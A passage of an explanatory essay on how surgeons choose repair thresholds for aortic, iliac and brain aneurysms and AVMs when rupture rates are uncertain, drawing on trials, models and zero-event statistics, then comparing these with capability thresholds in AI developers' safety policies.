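UKSAT has by far the longest follow-up. *Final 12-year follow-up of surgery versus surveillance* (Powell, Brown and colleagues, 2007) found slightly fewer deaths in the early-surgery group after 12 years, but the difference could easily have been chance. By then, three-quarters of the surveillance group had undergone repair. Of those patients, 6.3 percent died within 30 days of surgery, against 5.0 percent in the early-surgery group, a difference that could also have been chance. Treatment cost about 17 percent more in the early-surgery group.

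At an earlier stage of follow-up, the British researchers had found a modest survival benefit from early surgery. According to Zepf's *Tips from Other Journals*, they suggested that the benefit might have come from quitting smoking, which more of the patients assigned to early surgery had done. An operation may frighten people into quitting when a scan does not. If so, the patients did benefit from early surgery, but they could have gotten the same effect by quitting without it.

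*Immediate repair compared with surveillance of small abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Lederle, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) reports the results of the ADAM trial, which tested early surgery under more favorable conditions. The trial excluded patients at high surgical risk, and its operative mortality was unusually low, at 2.7 percent. Even so, 3.0 percent of the early-repair group died of aneurysm-related causes, compared with 2.6 percent of the surveillance group. Eleven patients under surveillance had a rupture, and seven of them died. Early repair did not improve survival in any of the age or size groups that the researchers had chosen in advance.

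Cochrane's *Surgery for small abdominal aortic aneurysms that do not cause symptoms* reviews all four trials. Researchers pooled the individual records of 2,226 patients from the two open-surgery trials and found a hazard ratio of 0.99 (interval 0.83 to 1.18). More patients under surveillance had ruptures, but most of those aneurysms had already passed the size for repair. Some of the ruptures behind the 1 percent hazard in the earlier calculation would therefore not have happened if every patient had undergone repair on time.

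The evidence on EVAR is much weaker. In PIVOTAL, only two patients in each group had a rupture or died because of the aneurysm, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial's results are compatible with early EVAR either halving or doubling the death rate, and follow-up was too short to detect the kind of late failures seen in EVAR-1. Cochrane rates the certainty of the evidence as low for EVAR and high for survival after open surgery.

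The one clear disadvantage of waiting in CAESAR was that some patients could lose the chance of EVAR. *Comparison of Surveillance Versus Aortic Endografting for Small Aneurysm Repair (CAESAR)* (Verzini, 2011) estimated that within three years about 60 percent of patients under surveillance would need repair, and that about one in six would lose the option of EVAR because the shape of the aneurysm had changed. Those patients would need open surgery, which has roughly twice the operative mortality. The effect on the whole group is small, because moving a sixth of patients from a 2 percent risk to a 4 percent risk adds about 0.3 percentage points to the average.

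### What the trials did not test

In these trials, patients under surveillance had surgery when their aneurysm reached 5.5 cm. The results show that waiting until 5.5 cm is about as good as operating earlier. They don't show that operating at 5.5 cm is better than operating at 6.0 or 6.5 cm, because no group was assigned to wait that long.

NICE's *Thresholds for abdominal aortic aneurysm repair* made the same point, that the evidence identified sizes at which surgeons should not operate but not the size at which they should. It advised doctors to "consider" repair at 5.5 cm because the committee worried that stronger wording would push unsuitable patients into surgery. The committee also declined to tell doctors never to offer surgery below 5.5 cm.

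*European Society for Vascular Surgery (ESVS) 2024 Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Wanhainen, Van Herzeele and colleagues, 2024) strongly recommends against planned repair of symptomless aneurysms below 5.5 cm in men. It no longer calls 5.5 cm a threshold. For aneurysms of 5.5 cm or more, it downgrades the advice to operate from the strongest class to "should be considered". It also lowers the rating of the evidence for that advice from A to C, the bottom grade, because the trials support repair above 5.5 cm only indirectly.

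### Calculating a better threshold

Without a trial, researchers have used computer models. A Markov model simulates a group of patients over a series of short periods. In each period, set probabilities determine how many stay under surveillance, have surgery, suffer a rupture or die of something else. The researchers run the model once for each possible threshold and compare the results.

*Size thresholds for repair of abdominal aortic aneurysms warrant reconsideration* (2024) describes a model of this kind that uses American life tables, recent rupture rates and registry data on surgery. For a 60-year-old man in average health, aneurysm-related deaths were lowest when surgeons waited until the aneurysm reached 6.9 cm. The best threshold was 6.1 cm for a woman of the same age, and above 8 cm for men of every age in poor health.

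Choosing a threshold somewhat above or below the optimum changes life expectancy very little. The man's life expectancy varied by less than two months across thresholds from 6.0 to 7.4 cm, as did the woman's from 5.7 to 7.1 cm. Operating at 6.0 or 7.4 cm instead of 6.9 cm would therefore reduce such a man's life expectancy by less than two months.

The best threshold also depends on which deaths the researchers count. *Current Size Thresholds for AAA are Low and Warrant Reconsideration* (Stone, 2024), a set of slides for a surgical meeting, reported that no repair threshold reduced deaths from all causes for the 60-year-old woman. This is probably because so few women like her would die of the aneurysm that even the best threshold barely changes how long the group lives.

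The same research group later took cost and quality of life into account in *Is 5.5 cm Still the Optimal Size Threshold to Treat AAA* (Stone, Columbo and colleagues, 2026). They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. They modelled a 70-year-old man in average health over ten years to find how high his yearly risk of rupture would have to be for immediate repair to be worth the cost.

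| What a health system will pay for one QALY | Break-even rupture rate, EVAR | Break-even rupture rate, open repair |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 (a common American standard) | 2.2% a year | 3.4% a year |
| $40,000 (close to the British standard) | 5.0% a year | 6.8% a year |

These rates are several times higher than the 0.3 and 0.6 percent from the simple formula. The formula counts only deaths, while this model also counts complications, late ruptures after repair and the cost of treatment. The break-even rate for EVAR more than doubles when the health system will pay less.

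In the model, one extra QALY from EVAR cost $1,233,000 at a rupture rate of 0.4 percent a year, and open repair left patients worse off. If immediate EVAR added $30,000 to the cost of a man's care (an invented figure), he would gain about nine days of healthy life. He might still want them, especially if someone else pays. A break-even rupture rate that includes cost shows how a health system should spend its money, but a patient who cares only about his own health would accept surgery at a lower rate.

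It is hard to know whether a real patient's rupture rate is above or below the break-even rate, because the published rates vary widely. For aneurysms of 5.5 to 6.0 cm, they are about 0.7 percent a year in the American registry, 3.5 percent in the pooled studies, and 9.4 percent among the veterans. In the model, neither operation is worth the money by either standard at the lowest of these rates. At 3.5 percent, both are just worth it by the American standard, but neither is by the British one. At 9.4 percent, both are worth it by both standards.

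Older models often supported earlier surgery. NICE reviewed a 2000 model in which open repair below 5.5 cm could be good value for patients under 72, and a 1994 model in which even repairing 4 cm aneurysms compared well with other preventive treatments. In a 2010 model, however, early EVAR cost more and gave patients slightly fewer QALYs. The committee thought most of this work was too poor to support separate advice by age or aneurysm size. Earlier researchers probably assumed higher rupture rates, which would explain part of the change.

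### Should men wait longer?

The best evidence for a higher threshold in men comes from the English screening programme, which found a low rupture rate for aneurysms just below 5.5 cm on ultrasound. Wanhainen and colleagues estimate that these aneurysms would measure about 5.5 to 5.9 cm on CT. They discuss a proposal to raise the threshold to 6.0 cm for CT measurements, and conclude that this may happen one day but the evidence is not yet good enough.

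Wanhainen and colleagues also warn about the common practice of ordering a CT scan when an aneurysm is just below 5.5 cm on ultrasound. This unintentionally lowers the threshold for surgery, because the larger CT measurement can exceed 5.5 cm, and the patient may then have an operation he didn't need.

Hassan, Frost and Bourchier (2024) argue in *Ruptured AAA* for a higher threshold, based on 164 patients whom surgeons in Auckland treated for a rupture. The median diameter was 8.0 cm in men and 7.6 cm in women, and only three patients had aneurysms below 5.5 cm. But, as with the small ruptured aneurysms in Stockholm, sizes at rupture cannot show how often aneurysms of a given size rupture. Surgeons had presumably repaired many large aneurysms before they could rupture.

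Hassan and colleagues also point out that patients now survive ruptures more often. In their group, 71 percent were alive after 30 days, but that counts only people who reached the hospital and whom surgeons chose to treat. Lyons and Crengle report in *Abdominal aortic aneurysm in women in Aotearoa New Zealand* that 62 percent of men and 80 percent of women with a ruptured aneurysm nationwide receive no emergency repair. Combining these figures with the Auckland survival rates suggests that only about a quarter of men and a sixth of women survive a rupture. So better emergency surgery has not done much to lower the 80 percent fatality in the formula.

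There are also arguments against waiting longer. The patient will be older at surgery and may no longer be suitable for EVAR, and the repair may not last as long. *Preoperative Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter Is Associated with Long-Term Durability*, an Italian study of EVAR patients, links the size of the aneurysm before surgery to how well the repair holds up years later. If repairs of larger aneurysms fail more often, a model that uses the same failure rate for every repair will overstate the benefit of waiting.

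National statistics offer some support for operating earlier. Wanhainen and colleagues describe an analysis that compared the United States, where more than 40 percent of repairs were on aneurysms below 5.5 cm, with the United Kingdom, where fewer than 10 percent were. The United States had fewer aneurysm deaths per person. Critics replied that the two countries differ in how they record deaths, how often doctors find aneurysms by chance and how much they spend on health care. In a separate comparison of several countries, those where surgeons operated on smaller aneurysms did not have fewer emergency operations for ruptures. Neither comparison is strong enough to outweigh the randomised trials.

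Surgeons in New Zealand often repair aneurysms in Māori men at the lower threshold of 5.0 cm, because Māori tend to develop the disease earlier and more often arrive at the hospital with a rupture. Lyons and Crengle do not cite a trial for this practice. The high number of ruptures could also come from poor access to care and the country's lack of a screening programme, and a lower threshold would not help a man who doesn't know he has an aneurysm.

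Patients may find a change in the threshold hard to accept. Biemond and colleagues cite interviews in which half of the patients believed that reaching the threshold meant certain rupture or death. A man who has spent years watching his aneurysm approach 5.5 cm would need a good explanation of why his surgeon now wants to wait until 6.0 cm, since his risk rises gradually and doesn't jump at either size.

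### The dispute over women

Guidelines differ on when to repair aneurysms in women because the trials included so few of them. Lyons and Crengle report that about 9 percent of the participants in the four trials were women. The European guideline recommends against repair in women below 5.0 cm and allows surgeons to consider it from that size, but rates the evidence as weak. NICE uses 5.5 cm for everyone. Its committee was reluctant to add a second unproven threshold for women because nobody had shown that 5.5 cm was the best one for men.

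Aneurysms were much more dangerous for women than for men in the British trial. Rupture caused 12 of the 85 deaths among women (14 percent) and 19 of the 411 deaths among men (5 percent), according to Vascular News' *No life years gained from early surgery*. The report of those results concluded that 5.5 cm was too high a limit for women.

Lyons and Crengle think doctors treat women too late, since a woman's risk of rupture at 4.2 cm matches a man's at 5.5 cm. Waiting also harms women more because they become unsuitable for EVAR at smaller diameters than men do. Surgeons in New Zealand operate on women at an average of 5.9 cm, well above any of the proposed thresholds.

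But the operation is also riskier for women than for men. Lyons and Crengle put women's operative mortality internationally at 6 percent for open repair and 2.3 percent for EVAR. In the Dutch data, after adjusting for age, women over 70 had about 1.5 times men's odds of dying within 90 days of EVAR.

In the break-even formula, the break-even hazard is proportional to operative mortality, so it doubles if surgery is twice as dangerous for women. Because the rupture rate doubles with every half centimetre of diameter, this raises their threshold by 0.5 cm. A rupture rate four times as high lowers it by 1 cm. If 5.5 cm is the right threshold for men, the threshold for women is therefore about 5.0 cm, or about 4.8 cm if surgery is only one and a half times as dangerous for them.

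Surgeons seem to have set the women's threshold at 5.0 cm by simply subtracting half a centimetre from the men's. That is about right on these numbers, provided 5.5 cm is right for men. If the men's threshold should be 6.0 cm, the same reasoning gives 5.5 cm for women, which NICE recommends for different reasons.

Biemond and colleagues doubt that women should have surgery earlier than men. They argue that surgery is substantially more dangerous for women, while rupture is only slightly more likely. If that were true, the formula would give women a higher threshold than men. However, in the larger data sets, women's risk of rupture is roughly three to four times men's. The Dutch records are good evidence on surgical deaths, but they include only people who had surgery, so they can't show how often untreated aneurysms rupture.

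WARRIORS is an international trial for 1,112 women with aneurysms of 4.0 to 5.4 cm, according to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces. Researchers will randomly assign them to early EVAR or surveillance, and compare ruptures and aneurysm-related deaths after five years. Lyons and Crengle, who receive funding for the New Zealand part of the trial, expected it to start recruiting there in 2026. Like the earlier trials, it will test only whether surgeons should operate below 5.5 cm, so it won't show whether some women would do better to wait beyond that size.

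### Older patients

Even if age has no effect on the aneurysm, an older patient is more likely to die in open surgery and has fewer years left in which a rupture could happen. Both favor waiting, but neither the European guideline nor NICE sets a threshold by age. Meanwhile, in the Netherlands, the average age at repair rose from 69.9 in 1995 to 73.9 in 2023, and the share of patients in their eighties rose from 7 to 21 percent.

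Dutch men who survive a repair at 80 live for a median of 6.2 more years, which corresponds to a death rate of about 11 percent a year if the rate is constant. With a 1 percent yearly hazard of rupture, the formula gives an 80-year-old about a 4.6 percent chance of dying of a rupture within ten years, compared with a risk of up to 8 percent of dying from open surgery. For the 70-year-old with the same aneurysm, the figures were 6 and 4 percent. The simple comparison therefore favours surgery for the younger man and waiting for the older one. The older man's break-even hazard for open repair is about 1.8 percent a year, nearly three times the younger man's.

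Biemond and colleagues therefore want thresholds that depend on age, and propose a study of postponing repair in older patients until the aneurysm measures 6.0 cm or more. They also suggest that doctors consider delaying or avoiding surgery in women over 77 who cannot have EVAR. For patients who can have EVAR, the case for waiting is weaker, because its risk rises much less with age.

NICE's committee decided against setting different thresholds by age because it had no evidence that the risk of rupture depends on age. That is a weak reason, since age affects the decision through operative mortality and life expectancy even if the rupture rate is the same at 60 and 85. A better argument against age-based thresholds is Cochrane's finding that the result of early open repair did not vary with the patient's age. But the trials it reviewed compared early surgery with waiting until 5.5 cm, and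 ADAM did not admit anyone over 79, so they offer little guidance about an 85-year-old with a 5.8 cm aneurysm.

The Dutch records do not show how healthy the patients were, and surgeons probably choose the fittest of their older patients for an operation. If so, typical 80-year-olds would have a higher operative mortality and fewer years to live afterwards than the patients in the records, and the case for waiting would be stronger than Biemond and colleagues' numbers suggest.

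Wanhainen and colleagues describe EVAR-2, a trial in which researchers randomly assigned people who were too ill for open surgery to EVAR or no repair. The operation killed 7 percent of those who had it. It prevented deaths from rupture, but over up to 12 years of follow-up the EVAR group lived no longer overall, because about two-thirds of the patients in each group died within the first five years.

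## What do doctors do when the rupture rate has not been measured?

Studies of abdominal aortic aneurysms have produced conflicting rupture rates. No one has measured the rate at each size for aneurysms of the iliac arteries, which carry blood from the lower end of the aorta to the pelvis and legs. Doctors call an iliac aneurysm isolated if the patient has no aortic aneurysm that also needs repair, and isolated ones make up about 2 to 7 percent of aneurysms in the abdomen. Hoshina (2026), in *Isolated Iliac Artery Aneurysm*, found no study of any population that gave the number of ruptures per patient-year at a given diameter.

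Surgeons have a threshold anyway. They usually repair these aneurysms somewhere between 3.0 and 4.0 cm, a range that Hoshina calls a "pragmatic consensus".

### A threshold based on ruptures nobody saw

The range comes from patients whose small aneurysms did not rupture. *Common iliac artery aneurysm* (Huang, Gloviczki and colleagues, 2008) reported no ruptures below 3.8 cm at the Mayo Clinic and concluded that surgeons could justify repair from 3.5 cm. *Natural history and growth rates of isolated common iliac artery aneurysms* (Steenberge, Caputo and colleagues, 2022) reported no ruptures at any size among its patients and also chose 3.5 cm as the threshold for repair. *A systematic review on endovascular repair of isolated common iliac artery aneurysms* (Charisis, Bouris and colleagues, 2021) found ruptures below 4 cm extremely rare and suggested raising the threshold to 4 cm.

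The same kind of observation therefore supports two different thresholds. To choose between them, a surgeon would need to know how many people had aneurysms of 3.5 to 4 cm, how long those aneurysms went unrepaired and how many ruptured.

Some surgeons have argued for a lower threshold in Japan, where one hospital reported that 20 of its 41 patients (49 percent) arrived with a rupture. Hoshina, a surgeon in Tokyo, rejects the argument because the hospital counted only the patients it treated. Suppose 1,000 people in a region have iliac aneurysms, and in one year 10 of them have a rupture and another 10 have surgery before a rupture. Half of the patients treated will have had a rupture, but the yearly risk of rupture for someone with an aneurysm is only 1 percent.

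### What can zero ruptures show?

Steenberge and colleagues studied 244 aneurysms in 167 patients. If none of them ruptured, the best-fitting estimate of the risk is zero, but a small risk could easily have produced the same result.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explain a simple way to find how large the risk could be, which they take from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If each case has a probability p of the event, the chance that n independent cases all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

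(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 244 aneurysms, the bound is 3/244, or about 1.2 percent over the whole follow-up. If the true risk were higher than that, fewer than one in 20 studies of this size would have no ruptures.

Calculating a yearly bound requires the patients' total time at risk. Cleveland Clinic's *Guidance for Surveillance of Isolated Common Iliac Artery and Small Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, which describes the same patients, reports an average follow-up of 62.1 months, or about 864 patient-years for 167 patients. With a constant hazard h, the chance of no ruptures in T patient-years is e^(−hT), which falls to 5 percent when h = 3/T. The upper bound is therefore 3/864, or about 0.35 percent a year.

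That calculation counts patients rather than aneurysms because the aneurysms were not all independent. At least 77 of the 244 were in patients who had more than one, and two aneurysms in the same person are exposed to the same blood pressure and probably have similar artery walls. Counting every aneurysm separately would lower the bound to about 0.24 percent a year, which is too low if ruptures tend to occur in the same people.

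The bound also assumes that the researchers would have known about any rupture. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, and for how long. Two of the Cleveland patients missed several years of follow-up, and when they returned, their aneurysms had grown unusually fast, by half a centimetre to more than a centimetre a year. If a patient had died of a rupture during such a gap, the researchers might never have found out. Surgeons also repaired aneurysms in 19 patients, at an average size of 3.3 cm, which removed some of the aneurysms most likely to rupture.

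The bound applies only to people like those in the study. The average aneurysm measured 2.3 cm when doctors found it, and 94 percent of the patients were men. If a tenth of the patient-years came from aneurysms of 3 cm or more (an invented share), the bound for that group would be about 3.5 percent a year. Steenberge and colleagues used the absence of ruptures to support waiting until an aneurysm reaches 3.5 cm. That absence is reassuring for a man with a 2.3 cm aneurysm, but it is weak support for waiting that long.

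Even for the smaller aneurysms, the result does not show whether to operate. In American hospital records that Hoshina cites, 0.5 percent of patients died in hospital after endovascular repair of an isolated iliac aneurysm and 1.8 percent after open repair. If an iliac rupture is as deadly as an aortic one, the break-even hazard for the 70-year-old in the earlier calculation would be about 0.08 percent a year for endovascular repair and 0.29 percent for open repair. Both are below the upper bound of 0.35 percent, so the true hazard could be low enough that he should wait or high enough that he should have surgery. Ruling out a hazard above 0.08 percent would take about 3,800 patient-years without a rupture, more than four times what the study had.

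Surgeons have made similar mistakes about the safety of operations. Eypasch and colleagues looked at published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder with no reported blood-vessel injuries that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the size of the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

Drug regulators accept that some risks will still be unmeasured when they approve a drug. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that do not threaten life. It recommends that companies follow at least 100 patients for a year, because if none has a serious reaction, the true yearly risk is probably no more than 3 percent. Regulators expect about 1,500 people to take the drug before approval, but even if none of them had the reaction, the risk could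 still be 0.2 percent. They do not expect these studies to measure harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000, though the guideline recommends more patients or longer follow-up if animal studies or similar drugs suggest a particular danger.

### Why the upper bound is a poor estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that a doctor who needs a single number should not use the upper bound, even though it seems cautious. In one of their examples, a dye that radiologists inject before a scan causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients and see no reactions. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the risk of the old dye, so a doctor who treated the bound as the risk would reject the new dye even though no patient had reacted to it.

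Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what someone believes before seeing the data. They assume the new dye is on average as risky as the old one, with a 95 percent chance of being less than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022 percent, with a 95 percent chance that it is below 0.11 percent.

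These figures are much more useful, but they depend on how well the old dye predicts the new one. When no events have been observed, the choice of prior can affect the estimate more than the data do. Suppose two doctors both start with a guess of 0.3 percent a year for iliac aneurysms. The first gives her guess the weight of one rupture in 333 patient-years, and the second gives his the weight of a tenth of a rupture in 33. After adding the 864 patient-years without a rupture, she estimates 0.08 percent a year and he estimates 0.01 percent. She would be undecided about endovascular repair for the 70-year-old, and he would advise against it.

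Using a high figure for a risk can also be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negative results and no false positives. If her parents had used the upper bound for the false-positive rate, they would have overestimated the risk of a false alarm and put her chance of having the disorder at only about 2 percent. The researchers put it at about 5 percent, using what they and the medical experts knew about the test.

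*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several upper bounds in a calculation makes the result more pessimistic than any one of them. If a surgeon multiplies the highest plausible rupture rate by the highest plausible chance of dying from a rupture, the true death rate is very unlikely to be as high as the product.

### Brain aneurysms

Researchers have published several rupture rates for brain aneurysms but disagree about which patients each rate applies to. About 3 percent of adults have a brain aneurysm, and most never know it. A rupture causes bleeding around the brain that kills more than half of patients, but treatment can itself cause a stroke or bleeding. *Estimating Rupture Risk of Intracranial Aneurysms* (Hall, Ewbank and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main studies of patients whose doctors left the aneurysm untreated, at least at first.

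| Study | Patients followed | Length of follow-up | Share treated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISUIA, US and Europe | 1,692 | 4.1 years | 71% of all those assessed | No ruptures in five years for the lowest-risk group |
| Ishibashi, Japan | 419 | 2.5 years | 31% | Higher risk than in ISUIA |
| SUAVe, Japan | 374, all with aneurysms under 5 mm | 3.5 years | 2.7% during follow-up | Higher risk than in ISUIA |
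| UCAS, Japan | 5,720 | 1.7 years | 48% | Higher than in ISUIA, slightly lower than in the other Japanese studies |
| Juvela, Finland | 142 | Up to several decades | Almost none | 24% had a rupture |

Patients in the lowest-risk group in ISUIA had aneurysms under 7 mm in the arteries that supply the front of the brain and had never bled from another aneurysm. The Finnish study, which was not limited to such patients, found a lifetime rupture risk of about 30 percent.

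One explanation is that doctors in ISUIA treated the most dangerous aneurysms, as surgeons do with abdominal aneurysms. They treated 2,368 patients at the start. They treated another 534 during follow-up, many probably because the aneurysm had grown or changed shape. In Finland, researchers followed every patient and doctors treated almost none of them. Hall and colleagues found that differences in the treatment rate accounted for 79 percent of the variation in rupture risk across the studies.

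But the patients also differed. In the Finnish study, 92 percent had already bled from another aneurysm and 47 percent smoked. The Finnish patients had the least treatment and the most ruptures, the Japanese came next, and the other international patients had the most treatment and the fewest ruptures. So nobody can tell how much of the difference in ruptures comes from treatment and how much from the population.

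If treatment explains the difference, the ISUIA rates are too low for a patient in London or New York, but if Finnish and Japanese aneurysms are more dangerous, the rates may be about right. PHASES, an analysis that pooled 8,382 patients from six studies, gave Finnish and Japanese patients their own risk categories. That assumes the population causes the difference, which nobody has shown.

Hall and colleagues still think PHASES gives the most balanced estimates, but only because they see no objective way to rank the studies. I would put less weight on that balance than they do, because if treatment caused the low rates in ISUIA, pooling them with the other studies' rates makes the average too low as well.

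The uncertainty is greater over longer periods. Follow-up across the studies averaged 2.8 years, but someone who learns of an aneurysm in their fifties may live another 30. In recent studies, estimates of the risk of rupture within a year range from 0.2 to 1.85 percent. If the yearly risk stayed constant and nothing else killed the patient, the 30-year risk would range from about 6 to 43 percent. Data from SUAVe and UCAS suggest that the yearly risk does stay constant, but data from ISUIA and a later Japanese study suggest that it falls with time.

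Hall and colleagues also found contradictory evidence on almost every factor that might identify the dangerous aneurysms. UCAS found the highest risk at an artery near the front of the brain, a location ISUIA had grouped with the low-risk ones. All the studies found that larger aneurysms rupture more often, but half found no difference in risk among aneurysms under 7 mm. Nobody knows whether a family history of brain aneurysms raises the risk of rupture.

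### The ARUBA trial

A randomised trial can show which choice turns out better even when the rupture rate is unknown. Researchers tried this for brain aneurysms in the TEAM trial, but recruited only 80 of the 2,000 patients they wanted. Researchers got further with brain arteriovenous malformations (AVMs), which are tangles of abnormal vessels that connect arteries directly to veins and can also bleed.

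*Medical management with interventional therapy versus medical management alone for unruptured brain arteriovenous malformations* (Mohr, Overbey and colleagues, 2020) reports the final results of the ARUBA trial. Researchers at 39 centres in nine countries randomly assigned adults whose arteriovenous malformations (AVMs) had never bled to two groups. One group received only drugs for symptoms, as needed. In the other, doctors also tried to remove or close the AVM with surgery, radiotherapy, embolisation (blocking the vessels from inside) or a combination. The researchers counted deaths from any cause and strokes that caused symptoms, including strokes caused by treatment.

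The researchers had planned to recruit 800 patients but cut the target to 400 when recruitment was slow. Of 1,740 people they screened, 726 were eligible and 226 entered the trial. In April 2013, the trial's safety board recommended stopping recruitment because the difference between the groups had passed a limit set in advance. After an average of 33 months, 10.1 percent of the group on drugs alone had died or had a stroke, compared with 30.7 percent of the intervention group.

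The gap persisted after an average of 50 months, when 15 of 110 patients on drugs alone had died or had a stroke (3.4 per 100 patient-years), compared with 41 of 116 in the intervention group (12.3 per 100 patient-years). Half of the patients who had a stroke or died after treatment began did so within about a day of their latest procedure. Many of the strokes had lasting effects. NEJM Journal Watch reports that among patients with at least 30 months of follow-up, 46.2 percent of the intervention group had a disability, compared with 15.1 percent of patients on drugs alone.

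Many neurosurgeons objected that the trial had tested the wrong treatments. Surgery is the usual first choice for the AVMs that are easiest to remove, but *Untangling the Modern Treatment Paradigm for Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations* notes that only 19 percent of the intervention group had it. Doctors confirmed that the AVM was gone in only 44 percent of the patients they treated. Surgery removed the AVM in 21 of 22 patients, but nine of the 22 had a stroke or died. Twenty-two patients are too few to judge surgery by, especially since some also had embolisation, but their outcomes don't suggest that more surgery would have reversed the trial's result.

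The short follow-up is a more serious problem, because treatment causes harm early and any benefit builds up over decades. Suppose the treated patients had no more strokes or deaths after the final count, while the untreated patients continued at 3.4 percent a year. The untreated group would take about eight and a half more years to catch up. At 1.3 percent a year, the bleeding rate in the largest series that Mohr and colleagues cite, it would take about 22. Assuming no more strokes or deaths after treatment is very generous to treatment, since many patients still had their AVM. But patients are often young, so even 22 years is within most of their lifetimes. MIMS's *Brain bleed risk from unruptured arteriovenous malformations lower than previously thought* (2025) describes a study of 3,030 people with a median age of 38.

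The trial therefore gave a clear result for the first four years without using a bleeding rate, but predicting outcomes beyond that requires one. Published estimates of this rate also vary. *Microsurgical Resection of Unruptured Brain Arteriovenous Malformations* gives 2.1 to 4.12 percent a year, while the study that MIMS describes found a lower rate than doctors usually assume.

Longer observational studies also disagree. Physician's Weekly describes one in which patients without intervention had less death and lasting disability than treated patients for four years, after which the two groups were similar. Kompetenznetz Schlaganfall's *Wait and see or intervene in the case of unruptured arteriovenous malformation* (2025) reports that treated patients in another study were more likely to be alive without a bleed after five and ten years. But doctors may have treated the patients with the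 best prospects, and survival without a bleed leaves out strokes from blocked vessels, which ARUBA counted.

*Contemporary management of brain arteriovenous malformations in mainland China* surveyed 63 specialists at 49 hospitals after the ARUBA trial, and all 63 still supported intervention for selected patients.

### Treating patients while collecting the evidence

TOBAS, a later study of AVMs, combines treatment with research. According to the trial record reproduced in Veeva's *Treatment of Brain AVMs (TOBAS) Study*, doctors should offer intervention for an unruptured AVM only within a randomised trial, because nobody knows the best way to manage one. The study compares death and disabling stroke over ten years, long enough to detect some of the benefits that ARUBA could have missed. Patients who do not enter the randomised part can join a registry, which records their treatment and outcomes.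 *Surgical treatment of brain arteriovenous malformations* reports that 30 centres recruited 1,010 patients between 2014 and 2021. Doctors chose surgery as the possible treatment for 229 of them, but only 77 of those entered the comparison of surgery with observation.

It is easier to enroll patients in a registry than in a trial. ROAR, a British study of brain aneurysms run by Hall and colleagues, has enrolled 20,445 patients. It follows them through national records of hospital admissions and deaths, which still include patients who move to another city or stop answering letters. The registry should give much better long-term rupture rates, but it cannot remove the effect of treatment, since doctors will still treat the aneurysms that worry them most.

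Surgeons need a rule for the patients they see now, and an unknown rupture rate does not by itself favor either operating or waiting. About 5 percent of abdominal aortic aneurysms are saccular, meaning they bulge on one side. Surgeons often repair these at any size because they fear an early rupture, although some studies question whether the shape adds any danger. Schiewe, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Surgical outcomes and indications for saccular abdominal aortic aneurysm repair*, recommend early repair partly because the risk of rupture is uncertain. They also found fewer complications in studies of smaller aneurysms, 17.1 percent against 19.6 percent, but the difference could easily be chance. For iliac aneurysms, where the risk is also uncertain, surgeons usually wait.

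Hoshina waits to operate until the aneurysm reaches 3.5 cm in patients who are fit for surgery, and says that this threshold is his opinion. Below that size he relies on growth, which researchers have measured. He scans the smallest aneurysms every three years, and switches to yearly scans once an aneurysm reaches 3 cm or has clearly grown.

When a patient asks how much safer an operation would make them, Hoshina thinks the honest answer is that nobody has measured the risk it would remove. He can give a figure for one of the operation's own risks. If the surgeon has to block the artery that supplies the pelvis, about one patient in six will have buttock pain when walking. He warns patients that the true share may be higher, because no study systematically asked every patient about it.

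## What do AI safety policies use in place of aneurysm diameter?

AI developers, like surgeons who treat iliac aneurysms, set thresholds without a measured rate of harm. They test what a model can do, and their policies call for stronger safeguards or a halt once it reaches a capability threshold, meaning that it can do certain dangerous things. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, a model crosses one such threshold when it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

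A risk threshold directly limits how likely and how severe a harm is allowed to be. For example, a company could decide that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people by more than one in 1,000 (an invented limit). A surgeon's equivalent would be a limit on the aneurysm's rupture rate instead of its diameter.

### Why developers measure capability

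Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compared risk thresholds with capability thresholds in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled, because they directly define how much harm is too much, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

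A risk threshold would be hard to check just by waiting for disasters. By the rule of three, which also applies to aneurysm studies with no ruptures, a company would need about 3,000 years of use without a disaster to rule out a risk above one in 1,000 a year. Ten models each used for a year without a disaster would rule out only a risk above about 26 percent a year.

OpenAI's criteria for what to track also leave few past cases to count. One of the five criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could have caused it in that form with the tools of 2021. The company accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

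Since 2024, companies have moved part of the way toward judging risk directly. Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of the overall risk from its models, and OpenAI has explained to regulators how it decides whether the risk that remains after its safeguards is acceptable. But both companies still define their thresholds by what a model can do, and they describe the risk mostly in words. OpenAI, for instance, links its threshold for weapons help to a "significantly increased likelihood" of terrorism, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low". (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.)

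### How Anthropic weighs risks and benefits

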